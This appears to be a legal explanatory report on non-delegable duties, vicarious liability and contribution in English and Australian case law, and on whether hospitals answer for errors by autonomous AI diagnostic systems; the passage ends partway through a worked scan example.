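# Who answers for autonomous AI: non-delegable duties and the personal accountability of executives

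## What does it mean for a duty to be non-delegable?

A non-delegable duty is a legal duty whose holder may hand over the task but stays liable if whoever does it fails to take proper care. The idea comes from the common law, the judge-made law that England largely shares with countries such as Australia and Canada. English judges have applied it since at least 1861, at first to people whose contractors left hazards in public places and later to employers, hospitals and schools. It matters more now that organisations give work to AI systems, which nobody can sue. Banking regulators have taken a different approach by making named executives personally accountable for defined parts of their firms, in the United Kingdom since 2016 and in Australia since 2018.

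The holder of a non-delegable duty may delegate the work, and usually does, but remains liable if the work is done carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered a ten-year-old who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The school authority had hired an outside business to supply the teacher and the lifeguard. The court held that the authority was liable if those two had been careless. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, distinguished a duty to be careful in one's own work from a duty to ensure that the work is done carefully, whoever does it. He took the point from Lord Blackburn, who said in 1881 that a person with such a duty may ask the contractor for an indemnity (a promise to reimburse) but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured". Only some relationships create a duty of this kind,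 chiefly those in which one party has a vulnerable person in its care.

### Negligence in four steps

Most claims for accidental harm in England rest on negligence, which is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue without a contract. The claimant has to prove four things.

- Duty. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, as a driver does to other road users and a hospital does to its patients.
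- Breach. The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. For doctors, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains, courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. A careful doctor who turns out to be wrong has not breached the duty.
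- Causation. The harm would probably not have happened but for the breach, and it was a reasonably foreseeable result. Foreseeability is a low bar. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews English law for reform, points out that even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that nobody need have foreseen the exact way in which the harm came about.
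- Damage. The claimant suffered a loss that the courts recognise, such as injury or damage to property. Carelessness that harms nobody gives nobody a claim.

### Four routes to liability

Suppose a hospital admits a patient, scans her chest and sends the images to an independent laboratory for reading. A radiologist employed by the laboratory misses a tumour that a careful radiologist would have seen. The laboratory reports that all is well, the hospital sends the patient home, and the cancer spreads during months in which treatment would probably have cured her. Four rules might require somebody to pay.

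The ordinary rule is that each party answers for its own fault. The radiologist is liable for the misreading. The laboratory is liable under this rule only if it was itself careless, for example by giving its staff more scans than they could properly read. The hospital, likewise, is liable only if it was at fault, for example by picking a laboratory with a known bad record or ignoring symptoms that contradicted the report. If it chose a reputable laboratory and had no reason to doubt the result, it has met its ordinary duty of care, and the patient's claim against it fails.

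A real dispute had similar facts. In 1995 a hospital in Jordan sent King's Healthcare NHS Trust, in London, a tissue sample from a pregnant woman. She and her husband both carried the gene for beta thalassaemia major, a disabling blood disorder, and they meant to end the pregnancy if the foetus had the disease. The London hospital could not grow the cells itself, so it sent the sample to an independent laboratory for a fee of £80. A technician there doubted whether the sample contained any foetal tissue, but nobody told the hospital. The hospital tested the cells that came back, which were probably the mother's, and gave the all-clear. The baby had the disease.

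The trial judge held both organisations liable. He put two-thirds of the damages on the laboratory and one-third on the hospital, which he thought should have asked about the quality of the sample. The Court of Appeal in *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009) disagreed and made the laboratory pay all of the damages. The two organisations had a settled understanding that the laboratory would speak up if it had doubts, so the hospital could reasonably take silence to mean that it had none. There was also no proof of causation, because the trial judge had made no reasoned finding that a question from the hospital would have revealed the doubts, and the evidence suggested that the head of the laboratory would just have offered reassurance.

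Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that another person committed, without any fault of one's own. Typically, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. The patient must prove that the radiologist was negligent, but not that the employer was. In the example, the laboratory is therefore liable, however well it trained and supervised its staff. The hospital is not vicariously liable, because the laboratory is an independent contractor, which means it works for the hospital as a separate business and not as an employee. Judges have extended vicarious liability to relationships that closely resemble employment but, as Lord Sumption noted, never to contractors who are truly independent.

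On the rules described so far, the patient's claim against the hospital depends on a staffing decision that she knew nothing about. The hospital would have had to pay if its own radiologist had misread the scan. Lady Hale, another judge in the swimming case, thought that the public would find such a difference hard to understand. She imagined three pupils hurt in equally careless swimming lessons. One goes to a private school, which has a contract with her parents. Another goes to a large state school that employs its own swimming teachers. The third goes to a small state school that hires a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, the third pupil would be the only one who could not sue her school.

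Under a non-delegable duty, the hospital is liable if the laboratory reads a scan carelessly. The patient must still prove that somebody was careless, but it need not be the hospital, and the hospital cannot defend itself by showing that it chose the laboratory well. Vicarious liability produces a similar result, but it makes an employer liable for someone else's wrong when the employer has done nothing wrong. A hospital with a non-delegable duty has breached its own duty, which was to see that the scan was read carefully. The person who read it carelessly therefore need not have owed the patient any duty. Lord Browne-Wilkinson took that view of hospital staff in a 1995 case, in a passage that Lord Sumption quoted with approval.

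The Australian judge Anthony Mason described a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken, rather than a duty to take reasonable care. It does not guarantee a good outcome. If the tumour was so faint that a careful radiologist would also have missed it, nobody was careless and the patient receives no compensation.

The hospital in the example would probably owe this duty, but there is room for argument. The Jordanian couple relied on the same duty and failed, because the mother had never been the London hospital's patient. Lord Justice Dyson added that tests on an admitted patient would be different, since they are part of her treatment, but he was speaking of tests done inside the hospital. The Supreme Court later held that the defendant need not control the place where the injury happens, which helps the patient in the example. But it also described the contractor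 as someone who takes over part of the defendant's care of the claimant, and a laboratory that only looks at images takes on much less of a patient's care than a swimming teacher does of a child's.

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the defect causes, however careful the producer was. On the facts given, this rule does not help the patient, because her complaint is about a service. If a faulty detector in the scanner had blurred the image, she could claim against the manufacturer by proving the defect and the harm it caused. It is less clear whether the Act covers software. Clyde & Co think that scanning equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, but that a chatbot a doctor consults probably does not. The European Union has settled the question for its members with a revised directive that, as Freshfields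 note, covers software sold on its own.

### Contribution

The patient can recover her damages only once, but where several parties are liable for the same harm she can usually claim the whole sum from any one of them. A party that has paid damages can then recover a share, called contribution, from another party that was also liable. Section 1 of the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* gives this right to anyone liable for the damage against anyone else liable for "the same damage". The court sets a share that is just and equitable given each party's responsibility, ranging from nothing to a complete indemnity.

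Suppose the damages in the scan case are £900,000. If the hospital and the laboratory were both careless, and the court divided the blame as the trial judge did in the Jordanian case, the laboratory would bear £600,000 and the hospital £300,000, whichever of them paid the patient. If the hospital was blameless and is liable only because of its non-delegable duty, it pays the patient the full £900,000 and can ask the court to order the laboratory to repay all of it. A laboratory that has paid through vicarious liability can in principle pursue its own radiologist, though employers seldom do. A scanner manufacturer that is strictly liable could claim from a maintenance firm whose careless servicing made the fault worse.

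A hospital can claim contribution only from a party that was itself liable to the patient, and the claim is useful only if that party can pay. The hospital can recover from a supplier that was not liable to the patient only if their contract provides for that. If the laboratory is insolvent and uninsured, a hospital with a non-delegable duty bears the full £900,000 loss, which would otherwise fall on the patient. Much of the rule's practical importance lies in such cases. The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them, so victims could sue the contractor. Lady Hale replied that this hardly applies today, when large organisations may outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Clyde & Co advise hospitals that buy AI tools to protect themselves by getting strong indemnities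 into the purchase contract.

### Organisations, individuals and penalties

A company or an NHS trust is a legal person, separate from the people who run it, and pays its debts out of its own funds. Vicarious liability falls on the employer, which is the company. The head of the laboratory does not owe the patient damages merely for being in charge when the radiologist made the mistake. To be liable, an executive would need to have been personally at fault in some way that the law recognises. The radiologist is personally liable for the mistake, even if the laboratory or its insurer is likely to pay.

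Compensation also differs from punishment. Damages go to the victim to make good the loss, and the claimant must prove that the claim is more likely true than not. A regulator or criminal court imposes penalties, such as fines, industry bans or prison sentences. Fines normally go to the state, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many offences also require knowledge or intent, which causes difficulty when the accused is an organisation. The Law Commission explains that prosecutors must generally show that a particular individual had that knowledge or intent, and then attribute it to the company.

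A non-delegable duty makes organisations pay compensation, while the banking rules expose individuals to penalties. A patient could therefore recover her full loss without any executive facing consequences, or receive nothing even though a regulator had ended an executive's career.

### When the delegate is a machine

The Law Commission defines autonomy as an AI system's ability to complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. Its example is an AI agent that, when asked to plan a holiday, picks the destination, compares hotels and books the flights. In this report, autonomous AI means an AI system that chooses and takes steps without a person approving each one. This includes software that reads a scan, reports it as clear and closes the file, but not software that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject.

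The developer is the company that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The two roles can overlap. In the Law Commission's account of a medical diagnostic tool, one company trains a general-purpose model, another adapts it for diagnosis, and the healthcare provider that will use the tool helps train it further on additional data. The provider is the deployer, but it has also done some of the developer's work.

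If an AI system that reads scans by itself replaces the laboratory in the example, there is no longer a careless radiologist. Three of the four routes required the patient to show that someone was careless, but the people who built, tested and chose the system may all have acted reasonably. Does the hospital's duty still apply when it delegates the work to a machine, and if so, what must the patient prove?

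The other question is whether naming an executive who will answer personally for such a system makes its deployment safer, or mainly produces defensive documentation, meaning records that people make chiefly to protect themselves from blame. The law firm Clyde & Co already recommends that clinicians who use a chatbot write down why they chose it, what they typed into it and why they agreed with the answer. This may make clinicians think harder about the patient, or it may only give them better records if a claim arrives.

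## When does an organisation answer for its contractors and employees?

An organisation does not usually answer for the negligence of an independent contractor it hires. Lord Bridge, a judge in the House of Lords, called this "trite law", and Lady Hale quoted him in the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). One reason is that negligence law rests on fault, and a hirer who chose the contractor carefully is not at fault. Lord Sumption gave another reason in *Woodland*. The hirer does not usually control the place where the contractor works, and so has little chance to prevent the accident.

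The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American case law by the judges, academics and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute, adds another argument. It treats the job as the contractor's own enterprise, so the contractor should guard against the risk, bear it and spread its cost. For example, a householder cannot tell a roofer how to do the work, but the roofer can insure against dropping slates and include the premium in his price.

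### Lord Sumption's five features

The council in *Woodland* relied on this general rule. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for Beryl Stopford, whose business was called Direct Swimming Services, and the council employed none of the three. Two lower courts had thrown out the non-delegable duty argument before any trial, so the UK Supreme Court had to decide the point on the written claims, with almost every fact still in dispute. Lord Sumption put aside the cases about highways and hazards and identified five features that the remaining cases share.

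1. The claimant is a child or a patient, or for some other reason especially depends on the defendant for protection. Lord Sumption thought that prisoners and care home residents would probably qualify. The pupil in *Woodland* plainly did.
2. The two parties already had a relationship before the accident. It put the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and it allows a court to infer a positive duty to protect her, which goes further than a duty not to injure her. The pupil was in her school's charge during school hours, and at school she had to do as the staff told her.
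3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty. Neither the girl nor her parents had any say in whether the school used its own staff or Ms Stopford's.
4. The defendant has handed a third party some function that is an integral part of the duty, and with it the defendant's care of the claimant. Swimming was part of the curriculum. In the pool, the teacher had the control over the children that a member of the school's staff would otherwise have had.
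5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral respect. The girl's complaint was that the people supervising the lesson had supervised it badly.

The last requirement limits the duty considerably. If the lifeguard had reversed her car into the girl in the car park after the lesson, the school's duty to see that the children learned to swim safely would not have covered the accident. Although she would have been careless, and was a contractor's worker there only because of the school, the school had not undertaken to drive her car. Lawyers call this collateral negligence, a phrase Lord Blackburn used in 1881. In the scan example, the hospital would likewise not answer for a laboratory courier who knocked the patient over in a corridor.

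Lord Sumption used the same reasoning to reassure schools that they would not answer for contractors on holiday trips, or for the theatres, zoos and museums their pupils visit, because the school gives none of them control over the child. Lady Hale said the same of a negligent ice-cream vendor. She was less sure about bus drivers, since a school might undertake to provide transport and put the pupils in the driver's charge. Both judges also pointed out that schools had until recently done most of this work with their own staff, for whom they were vicariously liable. The new duty therefore added little to the liability schools had always had.

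### Performing a task and arranging for it

The UK Supreme Court applied the list to a harder case in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017). Ms Armes came into the council's care at seven, and in the 1980s it placed her with two foster families. The foster mother in one was violent to her, and the foster father in the other sexually abused her. The council had chosen and supervised both couples with reasonable care, so she could succeed only under a rule that did not require the council itself to be at fault.

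The trial judge thought that all five features were present but still rejected the claim. He treated the features as only the first stage, then asked whether liability would be fair, just and reasonable. He feared that compensation would take money from children now in care and that councils would become wary of fostering. Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment in the Supreme Court, disapproved of this method. He said that the features are themselves meant to identify the cases in which liability is fair, and that a separate inquiry would only make results less predictable.

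Lord Reed reached the same result by asking what the council had a duty to do. If it had to provide the child's daily care, the foster parents were doing the council's job and their wrongs put it in breach. He concluded that it only had to arrange and supervise her care, which it had done properly. The Child Care Act 1980 allowed a council to "discharge" its duty to accommodate a child by placing her with foster parents. Regulations set out in detail how it must approve, inspect and supervise the home, which would hardly have been necessary if the council answered for every wrong committed there. The Act also let councils place children with their own parents or grandparents. A non-delegable duty would have made the council liable for those relatives' wrongs, giving it a financial reason to keep the child away from them.

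The same distinction explains two older decisions that Lord Sumption had approved. A school authority did not answer for a careless taxi firm, because its duty was to arrange and pay for transport, not to drive the children. The Ministry of Defence did not answer for a hospital that treated soldiers and their families, because the army had arranged the treatment but had not provided it.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a judge describes the task. In *Armes*, the trial judge and one of the appeal judges, Lady Justice Black, read the same Act and thought that the council had delegated its own job of caring for the child. An organisation that outsources its work has an interest in presenting itself as an arranger. The court asks what the organisation in fact took on, so its own description does not settle the matter, but where the duty comes from a statute, the wording may well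 decide the case.

### How far vicarious liability reaches

Ms Armes still won, because the UK Supreme Court held by four judges to one that the council was vicariously liable for the foster parents. Vicarious liability requires a relationship that makes it proper for one person to pay for another's fault, and a sufficient connection between that relationship and the wrong. The court found the foster parents' position sufficiently akin to employment. The council had recruited and trained them, paid their expenses and inspected their homes, and it could take the children away. They were not running a business of their own. The council had also created the risk by giving them authority over a child whom it could not watch closely, and it could afford damages that most foster parents could not.

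*Barclays* shows the limit of vicarious liability. Between 1968 and about 1984 the bank sent job applicants for a medical examination with Dr Gordon Bates, who saw them alone in a consulting room at his home. After his death, 126 people sued the bank, alleging that he had sexually assaulted them. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed two lower courts that had held the bank vicariously liable. The bank made the appointments and supplied the report form, but it paid Dr Bates for each report, he could refuse any examination, and he had other patients and clients. Lady Hale observed that much the same would be true of the bank's window cleaners or auditors. She held that courts need not go through the factors that had counted against the council in *Armes* when the wrongdoer clearly runs an independent business. A non-delegable duty would probably not have helped these claimants, because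 a bank does not have job applicants in its care as a school has its pupils.

Australian courts limit vicarious liability to employment. The High Court of Australia's *Bird v DP (A Pseudonym)* (2024) concerned a priest who abused a child in 1971 during pastoral visits to the family's home. Canon law gave the diocese control over the priest, and home visits were an integral part of his work, but he was not its employee. The majority refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships akin to employment because they thought this would bring "uncertainty and indeterminacy". The vote was six to one, according to Law and Religion Australia's *Bishop not vicariously liable for abuse by clergy* (2024). The majority accepted that people might call the result harsh and, as the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* records, left any change to the legislature. The Oxford Faculty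 of Law blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025) contrasts this with the law in England, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore, where a relationship akin to employment can be enough.

### Deliberate wrongs

The claimant in *Bird* also argued that the diocese owed him a non-delegable duty, but the court declined to consider the argument because he had raised it too late. The argument was also contrary to *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), in which a majority of the High Court held that nobody can breach a non-delegable duty through a delegate's intentional crime.

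The High Court of Australia overturned that rule in February 2026, in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese*. In 1969 Father Ronald Pickin taught scripture at a state school in New South Wales. He invited boys to the presbytery, where he lived, gave them alcohol and cigarettes, and sexually assaulted AA, who was thirteen. The trial judge had held the diocese vicariously liable, but that ground was no longer available after *Bird*. Five of the seven High Court judges held the diocese liable for breach of a non-delegable duty, according to Chamberlains' *How the High Court Redefined Institutional Duty of Care*.

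Three of the five judges, writing jointly, saw no principled difference between the diocese and a school. The diocese had put the priest in a position where he was expected to become familiar with children, it knew children were vulnerable, and it alone could supervise him. Its duty was to ensure that reasonable care was taken to prevent foreseeable injury to a child while the child was under the care, supervision or control of a priest acting as a priest.

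The *Lepore* majority had worried that a duty covering crimes would reach further than vicarious liability and would turn schools into insurers of their pupils. The judges in 2026 answered that someone who deliberately injures a child in his care has plainly failed to take reasonable care of the child. They also found it anomalous that, under *Lepore*, an organisation would be liable if its delegate carelessly let a stranger abuse a child, but not if the delegate was the abuser. Lord Reed had said in *Armes* that such a result "can hardly be right". The duty does not cover every crime an employee commits. Justice Edelman, one of the five, said that a school company answers for a boarding-house warden to whom it has given the care of the boys, but would not answer on this ground for a gardener who took an opportunity to assault one of them.

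AA received less in damages because the claim succeeded on a non-delegable duty instead of vicarious liability. The parties had accepted that the state's statutory limits on damages did not apply to vicarious liability for the assaults, and the trial judge had awarded $636,480. The High Court of Australia held that the limits do apply when the claim rests on a non-delegable duty, and cut the award to $335,960.

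The judges also disagreed about deterrence. Justice McHugh, who dissented in *Lepore*, had said that a school authority can deal with abusive teachers by weeding out likely offenders, inspecting without warning, forbidding teachers to see a pupil alone, and encouraging pupils and parents to complain. A claimant who relies on a non-delegable duty need not prove that the authority neglected any of these steps, and three judges in the *Lepore* majority thought that this would limit the deterrent effect. Justice Gordon replied in 2026 that the duty exists because the organisation undertook the care of the claimant, whether or not it deters anybody.

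A non-delegable duty still seems to give an organisation reason to take precautions. The organisation pays only when someone fails to take care and harm follows, so precautions save it money only if they work, however well documented they are. For child abuse committed since October 2018, New South Wales has added a different rule alongside the common law. The statute presumes that the organisation broke its duty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions, which gives it a strong reason to keep records of them.

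### Dangerous work and statutory duties

The cases that Lord Sumption put aside concern work that is hazardous in itself, and the victim may be a stranger rather than a child or patient in someone's care. This group includes the earliest English cases, which were about hazards in public places. In 1934 the Court of Appeal extended the idea to "extra-hazardous" operations, holding a firm liable after photographers it had hired set fire to a theatre's curtains with flash powder. Lord Sumption wrote that many of the cases in this group rest on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards and might be ripe for re-examination.

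Australian law gives the idea a firmer basis. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Pty Ltd* (1994), the authority had hired contractors to extend a building, and their welding set fire to insulating material stacked nearby. The fire destroyed frozen vegetables General Jones was storing next door. The High Court held that an occupier who allows a dangerous activity on its premises must ensure that whoever carries it out takes reasonable care. The authority controlled the premises, and General Jones had no control over what happened there. In an earlier Australian case, a landowner was held liable on the same reasoning for a fire its contractor lit on purpose, because the landowner should have known that the contractor would probably use fire.

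American law has the longest list of exceptions. The *Restatement* states the general rule in section 409, and its commentary says the rule is now mainly important as "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". Under the exceptions in sections 416 to 429, the hirer answers for the contractor's negligence even if it chose the contractor carefully. Several concern danger, such as work that needs special precautions (section 416), work in a public place (417) and abnormally dangerous activities (427A). Others depend on the hirer's position, such as a landlord with a duty to make repairs (419) or a business that keeps its premises open to the public (425). Section 424 covers safeguards that a statute or regulation requires. Under section 429, a hirer answers to people who accept a service reasonably believing that the hirer or its own staff are providing it, which can help a patient who does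 not know that the hospital's doctors are contractors. Section 426 excludes collateral negligence, much as Lord Sumption's last feature does.

In *Maloney v Rath* (1968), the Supreme Court of California applied these exceptions to an ordinary motorist. Mrs Rath's brakes failed and she ran into another car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly about three months earlier, but she had no reason to suspect a problem. California's vehicle code required drivers to keep their brakes in good working order. Under earlier cases, however, a driver could excuse a breach by proving that she had acted as a careful person would, and Mrs Rath had won at trial.

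Chief Justice Roger Traynor held that the duty to maintain the brakes was non-delegable, so Mrs Rath answered for the mechanic's negligence. He relied on section 424 and on section 423, which covers the upkeep of equipment for activities that threaten serious injury if the equipment is badly maintained. He refused to make motorists strictly liable for every brake failure, and this duty would not have made Mrs Rath liable for a failure caused by a flaw that no careful mechanic could have found.

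Legislatures can also create non-delegable duties, and the High Court of Australia considered one in *Pafburn Pty Ltd v The Owners – Strata Plan No 84674* (2024). The New South Wales Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020 requires anyone who carries out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid economic loss from defects, and bars them from delegating that duty. The owners of an apartment block sued the builder and the developer over alleged defects. The two companies blamed subcontractors and others, and relied on a New South Wales proportionate liability statute, under which each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the loss. A claimant who cannot find or sue one of the wrongdoers therefore goes without that wrongdoer's share.

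The High Court rejected this defence by four judges to three. A builder or developer that owes the duty must ensure that the people it gives the work to take reasonable care, and it is liable for all the loss their carelessness causes. So the builder or developer, not the owners, bears the risk that a subcontractor has disappeared or gone bankrupt.

### Is there one principle behind the category?

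The oldest complaint about non-delegable duties is that no principle connects them. Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that judges declared duties non-delegable without explaining why. Lord Sumption thought this unfair to the hospital cases, but he admitted that English law "does not have a single theory to explain when or why" such duties exist. The history supports the critics. Lady Hale acknowledged that English judges may first have treated the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work as non-delegable to get around the rule that employers were not vicariously liable when an employee was hurt by a fellow worker's negligence. Parliament abolished that rule in 1948, but the judges kept the non-delegable duty and later applied it to contractors.

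Critics in Australia think that the courts are again moving liability from one doctrine to another. *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird* (Gomes and Mohseni, 2025) argued that the High Court had closed off vicarious liability only to move the liability of enterprises into non-delegable duties, which Gomes and Mohseni regard as resting on "insecure foundations". They wrote before the judgment in *AA* and opposed extending those duties to intentional wrongs. They would have preferred judges to widen vicarious liability step by step, and called for legislation to reverse *Bird*. The outcome in *AA* bears out their prediction, since the diocese was not vicariously liable but was liable for breach of a non-delegable duty. The joint judgment accepted that the risk of broad liability without fault was "not to be lightly dismissed", but did not consider it a reason to treat crimes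 differently from accidents.

Defenders of the doctrine most often reply that the organisation assumed responsibility. Justice Edelman developed this reply at length in *AA*. The law does not generally require anyone to protect others, but someone who undertakes to do so must keep to that undertaking. He quoted an old example of a carpenter who need not work on a neighbour's house but, having begun, cannot leave the roof open to the weather. Courts work out what was undertaken from words and conduct, as they do with a contract, and sometimes the undertaking is that whoever does the work will take care. Lord Sumption also drew on contract, comparing a state school's duty to a fee-paying school's promise of careful lessons, whoever gives them.

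The weak point of this test is that often nobody consciously gave the undertaking. The bishop of 1969 never told parents that the diocese would answer for its priests. Justice Gordon answered that the test is objective, and that it is hardly unjust to hold an organisation to what its conduct showed it had taken on. But judges who agree on the test can still infer different undertakings from the same conduct. The joint judgment in *AA* described a duty to children under a priest's care, whether or not they were Catholic. Justices Gordon and Edelman would recognise the duty only for child parishioners, and Justice Gordon confined her reasoning to what happened at the presbytery.

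In *Burnie*, the High Court preferred to explain non-delegable duties by control, which it called the "central element". This explanation fits a landowner who allows welding on its premises, but it works less well for schools and hospitals. In a 1982 Australian case, the federal government was held responsible for a school whose teachers it did not employ and could not direct. Lord Sumption focuses on control over the claimant, who has to do as she is told, rather than over the place where she is hurt.

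That comes close to the third explanation, the claimant's dependence. A pupil or a patient cannot check the people who look after her and cannot easily leave. But dependence alone cannot explain the duty because, as Justice Edelman pointed out, a stranger owes nothing to a small child crossing the road, however vulnerable the child is. The judges therefore combine dependence with an existing relationship in which the defendant has taken charge of the claimant.

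Together these ideas account fairly well for schools, hospitals and the diocese. They do not explain *Maloney v Rath*, because Mrs Rath had undertaken no responsibility towards the driver she hit and had no control over him. Traynor thought that when negligence causes harm, the person whose activity caused it should compensate the victim, whether the careless agent was an employee or a contractor. Taken at face value, that reason would abolish the general rule about contractors, and American courts limit it to particular dangers and statutory duties. The term "non-delegable duty" therefore seems to cover two doctrines, one based on a relationship of care and the other on danger or statute.

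The choice of explanation affects the result in new cases. In the scan example, a court that looks for an undertaking or for dependence would probably hold the hospital liable, because it admitted the patient and she could not check who read the images. Only a court that requires the delegate to take over control of the patient would have difficulty, because the laboratory played a small part in her care.

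## Does a non-delegable duty still bind when the work is done by AI?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave a partial answer in July 2026 in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, and it explains how existing English law applies to new technology. The Statement does not bind any court, but courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker (2026), who advised on the new one. Lavy, Munden and colleagues knew of no case in which a judge had applied negligence law to a failure of AI. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately given no opinion on what the law ought to be.

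### What the Taskforce concluded

The Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" and deals only with unintended harm. An AI system is not a person in English law, so a victim cannot sue it. Nobody can be vicariously liable for it either, since that would require a wrong by another legal person. But an employer is still vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

The draft that the Taskforce put out for comment in January 2026 went no further than this and, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out, did not mention non-delegable duties. Respondents asked about what Lavy called "liability gaps", including the one that arises when AI causes harm even though the decision to use it was reasonable. The final Statement adds a passage, around paragraph 36, that closes this gap for some victims.

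The Taskforce gives three examples of non-delegable duties: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to the patients it treats, and the duty of anyone whose operations on a highway endanger the people using it. It then imagines an NHS trust using a diagnostic tool bought from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. According to Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare that the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

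The trust may be liable even if it did nothing wrong. In the example in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust may have taken all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) likewise explains that the holder of the duty can be liable without having been negligent in allowing the use of AI. After paying the patient, the trust can seek contribution from the developer under the 1978 Act.

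### Is an AI tool a delegate or a piece of equipment?

One objection is that a hospital that buys software is buying a tool, like a scanner or scalpel, rather than delegating its work, and English judges have been lenient towards people who choose their tools with care. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a fitter lost the sight of one eye when a fragment flew off the metal tool he was hammering. The manufacturer had hardened the steel badly, but the employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not reasonably have discovered the flaw. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable, even though its duty to provide proper equipment was non-delegable. Parliament reversed this result for employees in the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, but not for patients.

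The Taskforce's reasoning suggests that the fitter's tool differs from a system that reads a scan and closes the file. The tool took over none of the employer's care for the fitter, whereas the system does the job that the hospital undertook to do for the patient. Software that outlines a suspicious patch for a radiologist to examine is closer to the tool. So the more of the diagnosis a system carries out alone, the stronger the case for treating it as a delegate. A court could still disagree, because Lord Sumption wrote of functions handed to a "third party", and software is not a party.

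### When no human was careless

The last of Lord Sumption's five features poses a harder problem, because it requires the third party to have been negligent in performing the very function the defendant delegated. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, repeat that requirement in explaining the kind of duty the Taskforce had in mind. But an AI system owes nobody a duty of care and so cannot be negligent; only the people who built, tested, bought or supervised it can be.

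Often someone will have been careless, but a system can also make mistakes when everyone did their job properly. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from sample emails and forms its own rules for sorting new ones. Its developers didn't write those rules and cannot list in advance the emails it will get wrong. Checking every output by hand could prevent the errors, but it would remove most of the benefit of the system. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how a system failed, a negligence claim against the developer may not succeed.

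The Taskforce also compared an autonomous AI system to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with matches, the child's decision to strike one does not usually excuse the adult. Similarly, a careless developer or deployer cannot normally avoid liability by arguing that the system itself chose the harmful step. According to Whittaker's summary, liability is likely for what a system does autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. This reasoning only addresses causation, so it does not help a patient who cannot show that anyone was careless.

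### Three readings of the duty

A court could deal with the missing careless human in three ways.

A court could insist on finding human fault. The hospital would then be liable if the patient proved that somebody was careless, whether the developer, the firm that installed the system or the hospital's own staff. This reading stays close to the traditional definition, under which the hospital must ensure that reasonable care is taken, and care is something that people take. Parliament took the same line in the 1969 Act, which makes an employer liable for defective equipment only if a third party was at fault for the defect. The practical drawback is that the patient would need evidence held by others, including the developer's test results and perhaps the hospital's purchasing and audit records.

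Judges can lighten that burden. Mandagere describes an existing principle by which a court treats the claimant's evidence favourably when the defendant's own breach made proof difficult. The Taskforce suggests applying it to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. A judge might also infer from a glaring mistake that somebody had tested the system badly. But a developer with thorough records could rebut the inference, and the claim would then fail.

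Alternatively, a court could ignore the people behind the system and judge the work itself. On the competent-human reading, the hospital is liable if the system reported a scan as clear when a competent radiologist would have recognised it as suspicious. English law gives this idea some support. The standard of care is already objective, so judges hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, however hard the learner tried. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's view that the delegate need not have owed the patient any duty also suggests that what matters is how well the work was done. Courts would also find the method familiar. When a human radiologist misses a tumour, experts re-examine the image and say whether a competent colleague could have called it clear.

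The objection is that a bad result is not the same as a careless act. A court can treat the image as evidence of how carefully a human radiologist looked, and she can give evidence in reply. With an AI system, there is no human care in the reading to assess, so the court would be holding the hospital liable for a substandard output even though no one had been careless.

Finally, a court could treat the duty as a guarantee, so that the hospital pays whenever the system's wrong answer harms a patient, even if no radiologist could have done better. This goes against the cases, since neither Mason's definition nor *Maloney v Rath* makes anyone liable when everybody took reasonable care. It would also be odd for a woman with a tumour too faint for any radiologist to see to receive compensation if an AI system had read her scan, but nothing if a person had.

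### The scan example with numbers

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read 10,000 chest scans a year. The system closes the file on any scan it reports as clear and passes the few it cannot classify to a staff radiologist. Of the 10,000 patients, 200 have cancer. In 180 of them the tumour is plain enough that a competent radiologist who looked carefully would see it. In the other 20 it is too faint. The system misses 6 of the plain tumours and 4 of the faint ones. Each patient whose tumour is missed would have recovered with prompt treatment and has suffered damage worth £900,000. All these figures are invented.

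The carelessness, if there was any, could have happened in different places.

- The developer was careless. Its own tests had shown that the system often missed tumours in patients with pacemakers, and it sold the system without correcting the fault or warning anyone.
- The clinician was careless. The system could not classify a scan and passed it to the radiologist, who marked it clear after a few seconds without looking properly.
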